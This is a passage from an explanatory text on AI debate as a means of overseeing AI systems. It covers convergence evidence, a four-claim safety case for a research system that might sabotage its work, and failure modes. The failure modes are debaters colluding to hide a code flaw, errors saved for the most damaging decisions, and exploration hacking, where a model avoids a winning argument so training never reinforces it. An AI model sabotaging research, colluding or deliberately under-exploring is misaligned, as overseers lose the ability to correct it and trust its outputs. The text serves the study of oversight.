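No trained language model is such an oracle, which would have to find the best of 10⁴⁰⁰ statements every time. Adding noise helped in some of Chen and colleagues' small debate experiments. The guarantee also applies to the average of all the policies used in training, whereas a developer normally keeps the last one. In the two-stage game with strong rebuttals, for example, the debaters could keep cycling between misleading, rebutting, arguing plainly and restating, even while their average behaviour approached the equilibrium.

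Debaters' behaviour also depends on what they try to minimise. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) considers a proposer and a responder who meet repeatedly. If the proposer is right every time and can show it, the responder loses every round whatever it does. A responder that cares only about its worst case therefore has no reason to prefer one policy to another, even if one of them is never to point out errors. In an example in the paper, debaters who minimise regret make far fewer mistakes than those who minimise their worst-case losses.

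Kenton and colleagues looked for convergence by having each version of Alice debate slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Bob seemed to stop improving after about 25% of training and Alice after about 40%, with no clear cycles. This is encouraging evidence of convergence, but debaters can also stop improving because neither has tried the strategy that would beat the other.

### The safety case for debate

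*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl and three colleagues, sets out what else a developer would have to show. It imagines a system that does AI research inside a company and might try to sabotage it. One copy advises researchers but can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre that the company resets after each task. The argument has four claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to a global equilibrium of the debate game.
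2. Near any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the system is in use.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The first claim needs evidence that the debaters have explored enough strategies. The second needs a debate protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and human judgments that are reliable enough on the questions that come up. Buhl and colleagues limit the system to research questions partly because they expect people to have less systematic bias on them. The experiments on style and prior beliefs give reason to test that expectation.

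The third claim concerns systems in use, which have no opponent. Even a system that reached an equilibrium in training may drift from it or meet unfamiliar questions. The proposed remedy is to keep training it by debate during use. Existing experiments offer only limited support. Alice's answers stayed accurate on problems she hadn't trained on, but these came from the same collection as her training problems.

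The fourth claim matters because continued training corrects mistakes only after they happen. Let ρ be the most damage a single decision can do and k the number of decisions before the next round of training. The sketch requires ρk to be small compared with everything at stake. If no decision can waste more than one day of research and training resumes after 100 decisions, the system can waste at most 100 days before then. If one decision could release a dangerous system, an error rate of 1% would be far too high. A limit on the number of errors also doesn't prevent a system from saving them for the decisions where they do the most damage.

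Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques, but they hope that better protocols and exploration methods will change that.

### Collusion, shared weights and under-exploration

Collusion would undermine the claim about equilibrium in a different way. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) acknowledges that its simple model assumes the debaters will oppose each other. That assumption would fail if, for example, Alice proposed code with a hidden flaw and Bob saw the flaw but kept quiet because both wanted people to use the code.

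Collusion can't benefit both debaters in a zero-sum game if all they want is to win, so it breaks the assumption that R¹ and R² are their only utilities. To represent collusion, a modeller would have to add a node for what happens to the code and give each debater another utility that depends on that node. The game would no longer be zero-sum, and the debaters could stay silent in some of its equilibria.

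Using one model for both debaters, as Kenton and colleagues did, breaks the assumption that one debater's policy can change while the other's stays the same. An update to the shared parameters that improves Alice can also change Bob. In a mechanised graph, the policies Π₁ and Π₂ would need a common parent representing these parameters. Separate models would avoid this but double the memory needed.

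Copies also tend to miss the same things. If two unrelated models each overlook a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time, both overlook it only 4% of the time, compared with 20% for two copies that always overlook it together. The modeller has to add this shared weakness to the graph separately. It can let errors through even if neither copy is trying to collude.

Deliberate under-exploration, or exploration hacking, breaks the assumption that debaters choose the best available policies. Training can reinforce only what a system tries. If a debater uses a winning counterargument an average of once per million debates, the argument has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million debates. If the debater avoids it and uses it only once per trillion debates, that chance falls to about one in a million. The debaters' win rates could then stabilize as if they had reached an equilibrium,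 even though a better reply exists. Brown, Kirch and colleagues report that weaker judges and longer debates slowed improvement in debaters set up to under-explore, and that collusion did not explain the effect of longer debates.

Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to guarantee enough exploration, but they suggest several tests. A developer could have a trusted model generate many attempts and check whether any of them gets a higher reward than the trained system does. A developer could also fix Alice's policy and keep training Bob against it. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it didn't depend on Bob missing her weaknesses. But this test works only if Bob really tries to find them, and if Bob is a copy of Alice, he may have the same reasons as she does to hold back.
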